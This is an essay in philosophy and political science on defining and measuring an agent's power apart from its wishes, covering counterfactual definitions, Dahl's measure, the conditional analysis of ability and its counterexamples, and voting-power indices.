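# Measuring an agent's power to bring about outcomes, independently of what it wants

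## What does it mean to say that an agent has the power to bring something about?

In philosophy and political science, power in its most general sense is an agent's ability to bring about or prevent an outcome, whether or not the agent uses that ability. The agent can be a person, a committee, a firm or a state, and the outcome can be anything from a lit room to a repealed tax. The outcome can also be another person's action, so this definition includes power over people. For example, a general's power over a regiment is largely his power to make it march.

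People have written about power since Plato, but attempts to measure it are new. As late as 1957, *The Concept of Power* (Dahl, 1957) described the systematic study of power as very recent. One obstacle is that an observer sees what agents do and what they end up with, and both depend on what the agents want as well as on what is in their power. Measuring power alone requires separating it from the effect of what agents want.

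### Getting what one wants

Suppose a slave has a kind master and gets everything he wants. He likes the food and the garden he works in, and he has no wish to live anywhere else. But the master decides all of this in advance and takes no requests. If the slave had wanted to give up gardening or move to the next town, that would have changed nothing.

A free gardener next door could spend the same day in the same way and be just as content. The two men differ in what would have happened if they had wanted something else, which even a full record of what each man wanted and got would not show.

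The political theorist Brian Barry distinguishes luck from decisiveness in his essay "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?", which Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote and criticise in *Power and Luck*. He defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. Their sum is the chance of success, the probability that you get what you want if you try. Suppose a committee would pass a motion with probability 0.3 if its sponsor stayed at home and 0.8 if she campaigned. Her luck is 0.3, her decisiveness 0.5 and her chance of success 0.8. The slave who wants to garden has luck of 1, decisiveness of 0 and a chance of success of 1.

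Barry measured an actor's power by how much opposition it could overcome, that is, by the range of opposing preferences in other people against which it would still be decisive. In Lukes and Haglund's example, Mexico may get its way more often than Costa Rica because its interests coincide more often with those of the United States. On Barry's account, this makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

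An agent can also have great power and little success. A millionaire whose only wish is to have written a great novel may fail at it for forty years and still have as much power over everything that money can arrange. People can also raise their success by wanting less. Lukes and Haglund point out that people adjust their aspirations to what they believe to be feasible, like the fox who decides that the grapes are sour. If the slave arrived longing to leave and the longing faded over ten years, his success rose from poor to perfect even though the master had given him no more freedom.

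Keith Dowding, a political scientist at the Australian National University, extended Barry's distinction by arguing that some groups are systematically lucky, meaning that they get what they want without acting because of how their society is structured. In an interview with the magazine New Philosopher, he traced the idea partly to the study of voting, where people with the same preferences may always be in the majority although each has only one vote. His more contentious example is capitalists in a capitalist democracy. Governments that depend on growth for re-election tend to look after businesses whether or not businesses ask them to. Dowding allowed that capitalists might also be powerful, and proposed to test this by whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

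Lukes and Haglund reject this view. They argue that capitalists constrain politicians just by going about their ordinary business, without trying to intervene, because electoral prospects depend heavily on how firms behave. They also argue that a single match between someone's interests and the outcome may be luck, but a match that recurs for generations is not plausibly chance. Part of the disagreement is about the word "luck", which Dowding admitted sounds odd beside "systematic". The rest is about whether power requires trying. It seems better to agree with Lukes and Haglund that it doesn't, while keeping Dowding's test. Suppose business owners came to want a quite different economic policy. They have power over policy if it would change to match, even if only through their routine investment decisions, but were lucky that it suited them if it would stay the same.

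### The two-part definition

That test generalises. For any outcome O, an agent has power over O when both of these hold:

- if the agent wanted O, O would occur;
- if the agent wanted O not to occur, O would not occur.

Philosophers write "if it were the case that p, it would be the case that q" as p □→ q. With W(O) for "the agent wants O" and ¬ for "not", the definition becomes

(W(O) □→ O) and (W(¬O) □→ ¬O).

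*Toward a theory of social power* (Goldman, 1972) bases its account on this pair of conditionals. Neither refers to what the agent actually wants. At least one describes a situation that is not actual, and both do if the agent has no view about O. Two people with opposite wishes can therefore have the same power over O, and a person's power over O does not change when she changes her mind about it.

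Without the clause about wanting O not to occur, everyone would have power over the sunrise, because the sun would rise if they wanted it to. The slave would have power over his gardening for the same reason. Without the clause about wanting O, everyone would have the power to keep snow off Cairo in July, because it would not snow there if they wanted it not to. The conditional about wanting O holds for any outcome that is bound to happen, and the other holds for any outcome that is bound not to happen. Both hold only when the outcome would go the way the agent wanted in either case.

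| How O depends on the wish | If the agent wanted O | If the agent wanted not-O | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over O | O | not-O | the free gardener and his gardening |
| O is inevitable | O | O | the slave and his gardening |
| O is out of reach | not-O | not-O | the slave and the next town |
| O runs against the wish | not-O | O | a father whose son does the opposite of what he is asked |

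The definition as stated holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, which matters a good deal when several people affect the outcome. The conditionals also seem to hold in some cases where the agent lacks the power, and to fail in some where the agent has it.

*A Broad Definition of Agential Power* (Gilabert, 2018) defines an agent as having power with respect to an outcome to the extent that the agent "can voluntarily determine whether that outcome occurs". The word "whether" covers both the outcome and its absence. "Voluntarily" excludes the powers that an agent's body has merely as an object. A man who falls into a pond by accident displaces water, but he doesn't exercise agency in doing so, just as water doesn't exercise agency when it dissolves sugar. "To the extent" makes power a matter of degree. Gilabert observes that two players may each be able to win a game, yet one may be more likely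 to win if both try.

He deliberately keeps the definition broad. It includes power over oneself (such as self-discipline), power over things, and power exercised through brute force or persuasion. He argues that a narrower definition would settle in advance questions that people ought to argue about, such as whether a jailer who locks up a dissident is exercising power or has merely resorted to violence because his power failed.

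Not everyone accepts that power has to do with wants. Lukes and Haglund cite a judge, who has the power to sentence a defendant although her personal wishes are, or ought to be, irrelevant. The example is a problem for Barry and Dowding, who describe power in terms of actors getting what they want. It is less of a problem for the two-part definition, which ignores the judge's actual wishes. "Wanted" in that definition can also be read as "decided": if the judge had decided on prison, the defendant would have gone to prison, and if she had decided on a fine, the defendant would not have. Even then, her decision counts only if she reaches it by the rules that make her a judge, so a good account of her power has to mention those rules.

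### Having power, using it, and having the means

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never breaks. Fragility is a disposition, a property defined by what would happen under some condition, in this case a blow. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), Peter Morriss argued that power is also a disposition, and that much of the social science of his day had gone wrong in two ways by looking for something more tangible.

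An agent can have a power without exercising it. Morriss called equating power with its exercise the exercise fallacy. On that view, a sugar lump would be soluble only while dissolving. Vetter argues in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that someone who refrains from an action must have been able to perform it, since otherwise there would have been nothing to refrain from. Lukes and Haglund give the political example of the United States under George W. Bush, which showed its power by declining to ratify the Kyoto protocol on climate change. The refusal showed power only because the United States could also have ratified the protocol.

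The other error, the vehicle fallacy, is to equate power with whatever gives rise to it. Whisky can intoxicate because it contains alcohol, which Morriss would call the vehicle of the power. But containing alcohol is not the same as being able to make people drunk. Money, rifles and votes are vehicles of social power in the same way. The same chest of banknotes gives its owner great power in a city and none on a raft.

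In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, Dowding (2008) disputes how far this second charge applies, arguing that measuring power by resources is no fallacy if one measures the resources relationally. The power money gives someone depends on how much others have. For example, if everyone's cash at an auction doubles, nobody can outbid anyone they couldn't outbid before. This is a fair defence of a research method, because someone who knows what resources each party holds, and how the parties would use them against one another, can often work out what each could bring about. But they are then inferring a power from its basis, and someone who measures power only by counting money still makes the mistake Morriss describes.

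An agent's powers may not all be dispositions in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats dispositions and abilities as two members of a larger family of powers, and treats the reduction of abilities to dispositions as a proposal to be examined. The two errors Morriss identifies are errors either way, because abilities, like dispositions, can exist without being exercised.

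Morriss's other lasting distinction is between general ability and ableness. General ability is what someone can do in suitable conditions, while ableness is what they can do in the conditions they are actually in, with the resources and opportunities they have. Suppose a woman learned to cycle as a child, but her bicycle was stolen this morning and the shops are shut. She still has the general ability to cycle, but she lacks the ableness to cycle to work today.

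The slave has the general ability to walk to the next town, since his legs are as good as anyone's, but he lacks the ableness, because his master would have him brought back. A claim that he "can" or "cannot" leave is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the conditions. A physician examining him would ask about the ability, while someone studying what slavery does to a man would ask about the ableness. The two-part definition picks out the ableness if one holds his actual circumstances fixed and varies only what he wants.

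### Dahl and the demand for something observable

Dispositions are hard to study empirically because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Dahl's paper, published thirty years before Morriss's book, starts from that worry. His intuitive idea was that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right, as they were already doing, has no power over them, but a policeman who sends them left when they would have gone straight on does have power over them.

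Dahl turned the idea into a number. Let w be some action by A, and x a response by B. The amount of A's power over B, with respect to x and by means of w, is

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

Dahl imagined a student, Jones, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at one in a hundred, so M is zero. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably send his son off swimming (the bottom row of the table above). Dahl was willing to call this "negative power", but he conceded that people do not ordinarily think of it as power.

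Dahl's formula differs from the two-part definition by comparing what follows when A acts with what follows when A does not. Dahl noted that M does not depend on what A intends, and he considered only relations between people. Like Morriss, he did not equate power with its vehicle, since he called the resources behind a person's power its "base" and described the base as inert until someone exploits it.

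It is less clear whether Dahl equated power with its exercise. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* contrasts him with the sociologist Max Weber, who saw power as a capacity, whether used or not. According to the article, Dahl objected to inferences from a potential that might never be used, and held that power has an effect only if used. The article also reports a long-standing problem for that position, which the political scientist Carl Friedrich had raised in 1937. B may comply because B anticipates a reward or a punishment, while A says and does nothing. Yet Dahl's formula does not require A to have acted. A professor who has never threatened anyone still has an M of 0.98 over Jones by means of the threat, if those probabilities are right. But a researcher can estimate the probabilities from a record only if somebody has used the power.

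Dahl and two colleagues tried this with 34 United States senators who had served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. They wanted to know how a senator's efforts for or against a bill changed its chances of passing. No systematic record of those efforts existed, so they used the senator's recorded vote instead. Dahl recognised that a senator who takes no position, guesses which side will win and votes with it would rank highest, although he has no power over the Senate, which has power over him. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Like the contented slave, the chameleon always gets the outcome he favours but has no influence on it.

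Dahl thought that evidence of what senators did before the vote would expose the chameleon, but such evidence is rarely available. He ended the paper with a dialogue in which a strict "operationalist" proposes giving up the general concept of power and keeping only the various things that researchers can measure. The "conceptual" theorist replies that researchers need the general concept to see where those measurements go wrong. That seems right, since anyone who had defined power as agreement between votes and results would have had no way to see that the ranking failed in the chameleon's case.

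### Why leave the agent's wishes out?

Dahl wanted a quantity that a researcher could observe. Defining power by what would follow from wishes the agent may not have makes it harder to observe, but Morriss gave three kinds of use for the concept of power, and each is a reason to define it that way.

People want to predict what others may do to them, but they often do not know what those others want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) starts from this uncertainty. An agent's wants can also change faster than its means, so a country with a friendly neighbour still takes an interest in the size of the neighbour's army.

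We also need the concept of power to assign blame and credit. A bystander has an excuse if he couldn't have stopped something, but not if he just didn't want to. To tell whether he could have, we have to know what would have happened if he had wanted to step in, and his indifference at the time is no evidence of that. It is just as important not to blame people who had no such power. Dowding warned against assuming that if some people are powerless, powerful people must be stopping them. In *Power, Luck and Freedom*, he adds that our attitude towards luck in a social situation determines how much responsibility we think the agents in it bear.

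A reformer judging an institution also wants to know which outcomes it gives a person the power to bring about, whoever that person is and whatever he has learned to want. Someone who rated slavery by how often slaves got what they wanted would rate an estate with a kind master and resigned slaves highly. He would have to lower that rating if the master died and a cruel one inherited the estate, even though no slave's legal position had changed.

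Assessing an agent's power involves value judgements even when we ignore the agent's wishes. Lukes and Haglund argue that to say who has more power overall, one must judge which outcomes are significant, and that people with different moral and political views will judge differently. Dahl illustrated a version of this problem by supposing that he could get his son to bathe every evening and brush his teeth, while his neighbour could get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. He saw no single scale that would show which father had more power, and thought the answer would have to depend on the purpose of the research.

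## Is "it would if it wanted to" a correct account of what an agent can do?

The two-part definition of power rests on an older idea in the philosophy of action, the conditional analysis of ability, which holds that an agent can do something exactly when it would do it if it wanted to. Philosophers have found many cases in which this analysis gives the wrong answer, and a measure of power built on it could be wrong in the same cases.

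In 1748 David Hume defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has this liberty. Hume was trying to reconcile freedom with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. G. E. Moore took up the same project in *Ethics* (1912). He proposed that "she could have acted otherwise" means "she would have acted otherwise if she had chosen to", which can be true even if her past determined what she chose. As Vetter notes, philosophers who think determinism rules out freedom tend to reject this analysis. It also faces objections that don't depend on determinism, and those are the ones that bear on measuring power.

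By the early 1960s Patrick Nowell-Smith and Bruce Aune had extended the analysis from free actions to abilities of every kind. In its usual form, it holds that

S can do A if and only if (S tries to do A) □→ (S does A).

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard theory of such conditionals, which uses possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. Among the worlds where S tries to do A, we look at those most like the actual world and check whether she does A there. If she is in fact trying, the closest such world is the actual one, so we only need to check whether she succeeds.

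The analysis gets most everyday cases right. For example, it implies that a typical person can stand up, since she would if she tried, and cannot fly, since she would not if she tried. The encyclopedia points out that anyone who thinks the analysis is false has to explain why it comes so close to being true.

### Wanting, choosing, intending and trying

Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, recounts that later philosophers gave up Moore's verb, "chose", because people do many things without first choosing to, and because stopping to choose can spoil a skilled performance. "Intended" has a similar problem, since it commits the analysis to the view that every action comes with an intention. "Wanted" has a different problem, which is that people don't always act on what they want. A man may want to get up and still lie in bed until noon, even though he is able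 to get up.

Most defenders settled on "tried", because trying is not a separate mental event that comes before the action. On the account that Kittle takes as representative, trying to do something means doing whatever one thinks is needed for it. A woman trying to open a jar, for example, is already twisting the lid. But trying to do something sometimes prevents one from doing it. In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2023) discusses David, who can obviously breathe normally for the next five minutes. If he tried to, he would start thinking about his breathing and fail.

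Mandelkern also describes a lift in which someone has crossed the wires of the buttons for the second and third floors. A passenger who doesn't know this and tries to go to the second floor will arrive at the third. On the simple analysis she cannot get to the second floor, although she would get there by pressing the button for the third.

In *Agentive Modals* (2017), Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan deal with both cases by separating what the agent tries to do from what she ends up doing:

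An agent S can do an action A if and only if there is some action B, practically available to S, such that if S tried to do B, S would do A.

The passenger can reach the second floor because she would reach it if she tried to go to the third. David can breathe normally because he would breathe normally if he tried to play the piano for a while. Kittle points out that J. L. Austin and Roderick Chisholm had both seen the need for this change by the mid-1960s.

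This act-based version credits agents with more power than a conditional about wanting does. Suppose a tenant could stop the demolition of his building by filing a form before Friday, but he has never heard of the form. If he wanted to stop the demolition, he would write angry letters and the building would still come down, so he fails the conditional. On the act-based version he can stop it, because filing the form is an available action. Which verdict is right depends on whether we count his ignorance as a limit on his power. Someone predicting what will happen to the building should count it, but a lawyer asking which rights the planning rules give the tenant probably should not.

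### Masks and finks

A good golfer tries to hole an easy putt and misses. It is therefore false that she would have holed it if she had tried, yet she can surely hole putts like that. The example, which goes back to a 1956 lecture by Austin, shows that an agent can have an ability without satisfying the conditional "it would if it tried".

*Agents' Abilities* (Jaster, 2020) describes a large class of cases in which an agent has an ability but would fail to exercise it even if it wanted to. A swimmer can get a cramp, and a singer can go hoarse or forget the words, without losing the ability to swim or sing. Philosophers call the cramp a mask, which is something that stops a disposition from showing without removing it. Packing around a crystal glass masks its fragility, because the glass is still fragile but wouldn't break if struck.

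Aune suggested adding "and nothing interferes" to the condition. Jaster gives two reasons why this doesn't work. First, no list of possible interferences would be complete. In Michael Fara's example, a kazoo won't buzz if someone stuffs it with paper, waxes its reed or dips the end in honey, and there are always more ways to stop it. If "nothing interferes" instead means that nothing prevents the agent from succeeding, the condition becomes trivial and implies that everyone can do everything. Second, the list would differ from person to person. Two darts players may each hit the bull's-eye seven times in ten but fail in quite different conditions, so no single list of interferences describes the ability they share.

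A fink is something that would change a disposition as soon as a test of it began. The standard example is a crystal glass that would turn to steel if anyone were about to strike it. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. For an agent, the trigger can be the wish or the attempt. Imagine a woman whose legs are as strong as anyone's while she sits reading, but who has an illness that would paralyse them whenever she tried to stand.

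Several philosophers, the new dispositionalists, concluded that the problem is the use of conditionals, not the link between ability and the will. Conditionals also fail to capture fragility, even though glasses are clearly fragile. Fara therefore proposed that an agent has the ability to do A in given circumstances if and only if she is disposed to do A when she tries to in those circumstances. The swimmer with cramp keeps the disposition, so she keeps the ability. Kadri Vihvelin gives conditionals a larger role than Fara does, but requires success only in a suitable proportion of cases.

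To deal with finks, Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, adapt a definition that Lewis gave for dispositions. An agent has the ability to do A at a time t if and only if

- she has some intrinsic property B, such as a skill, from t until some later time, and
- if suitable conditions held during that period, those conditions and her having B would together cause her to do A, with B being all that the cause requires on her side.

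The suitable conditions include external ones, such as having a violin at hand, and internal ones, such as wanting to play it. The definition assumes that the agent keeps B throughout, so a change that her own attempt would cause doesn't count against her having the ability. The woman with the strange illness would stand if her legs stayed as they are, so she has the ability to stand.

Randolph Clarke objected that this is not what most people mean by being able to do something. If something would stop me from acting as soon as I tried, and I can't control whether it is there or what it does, I am in an ordinary sense unable to act. According to the encyclopedia, a new dispositionalist could reply by distinguishing general ability from what philosophers of action call specific ability, which is close to Morriss's ableness. The woman would then have the general ability to stand but not the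 specific one.

Clarke's sense is the more useful one for measuring power. Suppose a prisoner's cell is unlocked, but a guard would lock it the moment the prisoner decided to leave. The prisoner has no more power to leave than if the door had been locked all along, and the plain conditional "he would leave if he wanted to" is correctly false. In the reverse case, where the cell is locked but the guard would open it the moment the prisoner wanted to go, the conditional is correctly true. Masks and finks are serious objections to the conditional as an account of skill or strength, but much weaker objections to it as an account of what an agent could bring about as things stand.

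That still doesn't explain the golfer's case, since she may have missed on a calm day with nothing in her way. Jaster proposes counting successes. In the encyclopedia's simplified version, an agent can do A if and only if she does A in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. A golfer who would hole such a putt in 95 situations out of 100 can hole it, even if she misses once. A researcher who wants a measure rather than a yes or no can drop the threshold and report the 95 per cent.

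But a single proportion can hide the difference, drawn in Kikkert's *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, between having firm control over an act in one's present circumstances and being able to perform it across a wide range of circumstances. Suppose one golfer holes every short putt in still air and none in wind, while another holes half of them in any weather. If half the situations we consider are windy, both score 50 per cent. On a calm afternoon, though, the first golfer is certain to hole a short putt and the second has an even chance.

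### The agent who cannot want to

Keith Lehrer published the best-known objection to the conditional analysis in 1968. He imagines being offered a bowl of small red sugar balls when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, so the conditional is true of him. But his aversion stops him from choosing to, so he can't take one. Chisholm had made a similar objection two years earlier.

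Jaster adds the cases of a patient in a coma and a brainwashed cult member, and uses possible worlds to explain why the account fails. The coma stops the patient from intending anything, so the closest worlds in which she intends to raise her arm are ones in which she isn't in a coma, and in those worlds her arm goes up. The account therefore wrongly implies that she can raise her arm, because those worlds lack the coma that makes her unable to.

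Donald Davidson thought the trouble came from putting a verb of action after "if", since we can always ask whether the agent is able to do that first action. He proposed instead the condition that the agent would do A if she had beliefs and desires that gave her a reason to. The encyclopedia replies that someone with Lehrer's aversion may be as incapable of the desire as of the choice. So "wanted" has the same problem as "chose" or "tried". A defender can say that the analysis covers only non-psychological ability, and that in this limited sense Lehrer can take the sweet. But the ordinary word "can" seems to cover psychological ability too.

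A natural further requirement is that the agent be able to form the intention to do A. Jaster accepts this requirement but argues that the simple conditional analysis can't explain it. Applying the analysis again would mean asking whether the agent would intend to do A if she intended to intend it, and so on forever.

In 1967 Chisholm tried adding a different condition, that no cause already in place be sufficient to stop the agent from trying. Kittle replies with the case of Kasumi, who is deciding one afternoon between a bike ride and a novel. Without knowing it, she is in a prize draw, and there is a 0.01 per cent chance that at 1:05 someone will ring to say she has won a car. If the call came, she would only have to confirm her details. The phone doesn't ring. If Kasumi had tried at 1:06 to claim the prize, she would have got it, and before 1:05 nothing ruled out her trying. But she never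 had the power to claim a car she didn't know she might win.

The 2017 analysis includes the words "practically available" to solve this problem. An action typically counts as practically available if the agent could reasonably decide in favour of it, given the goal in question. Taking the sweet is therefore not practically available to a man too frightened to consider it. Kittle answers that a man can have a phobia without realising it. He might think the matter over, reasonably decide to have a red sweet, and then find himself unable even to reach for it. Taking one counted as practically available to him, so the analysis wrongly implies that he can do it.

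Kittle's deeper objection is that analyses based on trying are circular. Their defenders chose "tried" because trying is acting under another description, so asking whether someone can try is asking whether she can act, which the analysis was supposed to answer. If the extra condition correctly states when someone can try, it is already a complete account of ability and the conditional adds nothing; otherwise, cases like Lehrer's are counterexamples again. An analysis based on choosing is merely incomplete, because choosing is one special kind of act and could have its own account. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan had denied that they were explaining ability in wholly independent terms, but Kittle thinks this doesn't save their analysis.

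Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that the new dispositionalists' view inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Fara thinks his version can deal with agents who cannot try, but Clarke doubts it.

Kittle's argument seems right as an objection to a definition of ability, but it matters less for measurement. A researcher studying a shareholder's power can assume that the shareholder is able to vote and ask what would follow if she voted one way or the other. The researcher needs a list of the shareholder's options, which can come from the company's rules, but doesn't need a theory of what makes something an option. However, the rules can't settle whether the list should include a vote that the shareholder could never bring herself to cast.

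### "Can" as mere possibility

Some philosophers and linguists define ability without mentioning the will. On the existential analysis, S can do A if and only if S does A in at least one possible world compatible with the relevant facts about S and her circumstances. A swallow can fly if nothing is holding it down, but a penguin can't because its build rules out flying. Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer let the context determine which facts are relevant, so one definition covers both general ability and ableness. The conditional analysis is arguably a special case, in which the only world that counts is the closest one where S tries.

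The main worry about the existential analysis is that it makes abilities too easy to have. Mandelkern's example is Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bull's-eye about once in a thousand throws. Nothing about her or the dartboard rules out a hit on her next throw, so the analysis implies that it is certain she can hit the bull's-eye on that throw, which few people would accept.

Anthony Kenny argued in the 1970s that ability is not a kind of possibility. He could draw a card that is either red or black from a shuffled pack on request, but he could not draw a red card on request, or a black one. The existential analysis says that an agent can do something if there is a possible world in which the agent does it. Any world in which Kenny draws a red or black card is one in which he draws a red card or one in which he draws a black card, so the analysis implies that he has at least one of the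 two abilities he denied having. Mark Brown replied by replacing the single world with a set of worlds. On views like his, the agent must succeed in every world in a suitable set, which restores the idea that ability requires some control.

Philosophers still dispute whether ability requires control. Boylan's *Abilities and Success* describes intuitions on both sides. Once someone has sunk a putt, we have to admit that she was able to. Before she plays it, the claim that she can sink it sounds much stronger, as if she controlled the result. In the 2017 paper, Mandelkern and his two colleagues held that ability requires control, but by 2023 he had changed his mind because of how people assign probabilities to abilities.

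He asks how likely it is that Susie will be able to hit the bull's-eye at three o'clock. The natural answer is 0.1 per cent. If ability required control, the answer would be zero, since she certainly has no control over where the dart goes. If ability were mere possibility, the answer would be close to 100 per cent, since a hit is almost certainly possible. The conditional analysis gives the natural answer, because the chance that she will hit the bull's-eye if she tries is 0.1 per cent.

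To rule out that people who answer this way are just giving the chance that Susie *will* hit the bull's-eye, Mandelkern supposes that there is only an even chance that she will throw at all. The chance that she will hit it falls to 0.05 per cent, but the chance that she *can* hit it still seems to be 0.1 per cent. He claims that the probability that S can do A is normally the probability that S does A given that S tries to. His evidence is his own judgement, some informal polling and a few speakers of Hindi and French, so a proper experiment could still overturn the claim.

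The act-based version runs into difficulty here. Someone hands Ann two shuffled packs and asks her to draw a club without looking. Most people put the chance that she can do it at 1/4. If drawing from each pack counts as a separate action, however, the act-based version makes it the chance that at least one of the two draws would produce a club:

1/4 + 1/4 − (1/4 × 1/4) = 7/16.

Mandelkern suspects people are bad at judging combinations of conditionals. A lottery with a thousand tickets raises the same issue. If "buy a ticket" is one action, Louise has one chance in a thousand of being able to win, but if buying each ticket is a separate action, she is certain to be able to win, because one of those purchases would win. A measure of power that counts what some available action would bring about has to specify how finely it divides actions. It may also have to leave out actions that the agent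 cannot tell apart.

Even if Mandelkern is right that a fluke shows ability, a fluke does not show power. Suppose Kenny takes the top card of a pack and it is red. If he had wanted a red card, he would have got one, but if he had wanted a black card, he would still have got the red one, so he has no power over the colour. If we defined power by what he might draw, rather than by what he would draw if he wanted to, he would seem to have that power, since he might draw a red card and he might draw a black one. This is a good reason to define power with conditionals, whatever linguists decide about the word "can".

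### What a measurer has to settle

The conditional analysis describes how an outcome depends on an agent's will, which is what a measure of power needs, but it does not capture everything people mean by "can". The condition "if the agent wanted something else" is also incomplete until we say how the agent came to want it and what else would be different.

In defending free will, Sekatskaya and Schurz describe two ways to imagine an agent having a different wish. On the backtracking approach, we suppose that the past was different in whatever way would have led to the new wish. On the local-miracle approach, we keep the past as it was until shortly before the agent acts, then let a small exception to the laws of nature produce the wish. If we ask what would have led the contented slave to want to leave, the most likely answer may be a crueller master, and then we are no longer measuring his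 power under the master he has. The local-miracle approach is better for measurement because it changes the wish and little else.

Whether an agent would succeed if it wanted to also depends on when we suppose the desire began. If a woman's desire to play a violin sonata tonight began this morning, she would fail, but if it began when she was six, she might well succeed. Both answers are correct, so a claim about her power over tonight's performance has to specify when we suppose the desire began.

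Next, the measurer has to decide what to hold fixed. In the case of the prisoner with the unlocked door, the guard is actually sitting still. If we assume he would go on sitting there, the prisoner would walk out. We should instead hold fixed how the guard would respond, since that is what keeps the prisoner in. The measurer also has to decide whether to hold the agent's beliefs fixed, as the tenant's case shows, because giving him a new wish does not tell him about the form.

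Deciding what to vary and what to hold fixed is hardest when an agent cannot come to want something. The patient in a coma is the easier case. If we gave her the wish to raise her arm and left the rest of her brain as it is, the arm would presumably stay where it was, so she has no power to raise it. The man in Lehrer's example is harder to classify because his aversion is both a fact about what he wants and an obstacle to what he can do. He has power over whether he eats the sweet if we treat the aversion as a preference and vary it, but not if we treat it as part of his condition and hold it fixed.

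I would make that choice according to the purpose.

 

We should treat an agent's aversion to an act as fixed when assigning blame, since it is unfair to hold someone responsible for not doing what he could not bring himself to do. But we should let the aversion vary when judging how much power a position gives someone. Suppose a president could never bring himself to order a nuclear strike. If he did want one, the missiles would be launched, just as they would have been for a more ruthless predecessor. His character gives neighbouring countries good reason to fear him less, but he has the same power over the missiles that his predecessor had.

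## Whose preferences should a measure of power ignore?

The two-part definition measures an agent's power by what would follow if the agent wanted something else, so what it actually wants makes no difference. The definition doesn't settle how to treat everyone else's preferences. Suppose a finance minister needs a majority of her cabinet to change a tax. If her colleagues would go along with whatever she proposed, she has great power over the tax. But under the cabinet's rules alone, she has one vote, the same as every other member.

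### Becoming freer by wanting less

Philosophers of freedom have their own reason to ignore an agent's preferences. If people were free whenever nothing stopped them from doing what they wanted, a prisoner could become free by no longer wanting to leave. Dowding and van Hees (2007), in *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom*, call this Berlin's problem, after Isaiah Berlin.

Theorists of negative freedom (freedom from interference by other people) generally avoid the problem by leaving preferences out. Carter and Kramer (2008), in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*, give the strictest version, in which a person is unfree to do something if and only if other people's conduct or dispositions prevent him from doing it. The word "dispositions" covers a guard who is sitting still but would lock the cell if the prisoner got up.

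Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, defines power as the ability to force an outcome and freedom as being unprevented. Freedom in this sense is weaker than power. Anyone who has the power to do something is also free to do it, but a person can be free to do something without having the power to do it, like a millionaire who can't write a great novel even though nobody is preventing him.

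Dowding and van Hees argue that ignoring preferences also has counterintuitive results. Suppose the council locks the village library and a farmer locks his slurry tank. Each takes away one thing a villager could otherwise do, and if preferences count for nothing, it is hard to say why losing the library is worse. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, who in 1990 gave axioms for measuring freedom by the number of options, noticed a similar difficulty. A traveller who can already take a blue car gains an option if someone also offers him a red one, but he is hardly any freer.

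These examples show that we need some standard of value to say how much an option matters, but they don't show that the agent's present wishes should decide which options he has. The villager lost an option when he lost the use of the library, even though he hates books.

A change in preferences can also affect freedom through other people. If the neighbours learn that a man now wants to burn down the town hall, they may bar him from entering it. A preference-free definition can accept that he is now less free, because the neighbours' actions reduced his freedom. But anyone who imagines an agent with a new wish when measuring its freedom has to decide whether other people find out about that wish.

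### Power from the rules alone

Voting theorists have argued most about whether to ignore other people's preferences. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) quotes Felsenthal and Machover, who distinguish a voter's influence over the outcome from the share of a prize the voter can expect to receive. They also separate a priori voting power, which comes solely from the decision rule, from actual voting power, which depends on diplomacy, political pressure and what the members want. In a committee of three that decides by majority, everyone has the same a priori power even if two members always agree and the third always loses.

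Felsenthal and Machover chose to study a priori power. They thought actual power was too complicated to analyse, especially for judging whether a constitution is fair. They also feared that taking all the real forces into account would turn the question of who can get what into one of who does get what.

Ignoring everyone's preferences makes sense when designing a constitution. Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, accept that whoever sets fair voting weights for the countries of the European Union should disregard the countries' particular interests, which may change at the next election. But they contrast this with advising Margaret Thatcher during the negotiations over the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the single market. She needed to know what she could achieve given the interests of the governments she was negotiating with.

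### How far does the outcome move?

In 1999 Bernard Steunenberg and two colleagues proposed an index of power. They used game theory to predict the outcome for many possible combinations of players' preferences, and counted a player as more powerful the closer the outcome came, on average, to what that player wanted.

Napel and Widgrén objected that this index measures success rather than power. In one example, three voters choose by majority among −1, 0 and 1, and 0 stands unless a majority prefers one of the other two. The first voter always wants 0, while each of the others is equally likely to want any of the three. On average the outcome lies 2/9 from the first voter's ideal and 4/9 from each of the others' ideals, so the index ranks him as the most powerful, even though the outcomes would be the same if he lost his vote. Similarly, Luxembourg had too few votes under the Treaty of Rome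 ever to be decisive, but it did well because its views were so close to those of Belgium and the Netherlands.

Napel and Widgrén proposed instead to measure how far the outcome shifts when an agent's preferences shift, and they developed this approach further in a 2004 article. If λᵢ is agent i's ideal point and x* is the outcome that game theory predicts, the agent's power in a given situation is the derivative

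∂x* / ∂λᵢ.

A value of 1 means the outcome moves as far as the agent's ideal does, and a value of 0 means the outcome doesn't move.

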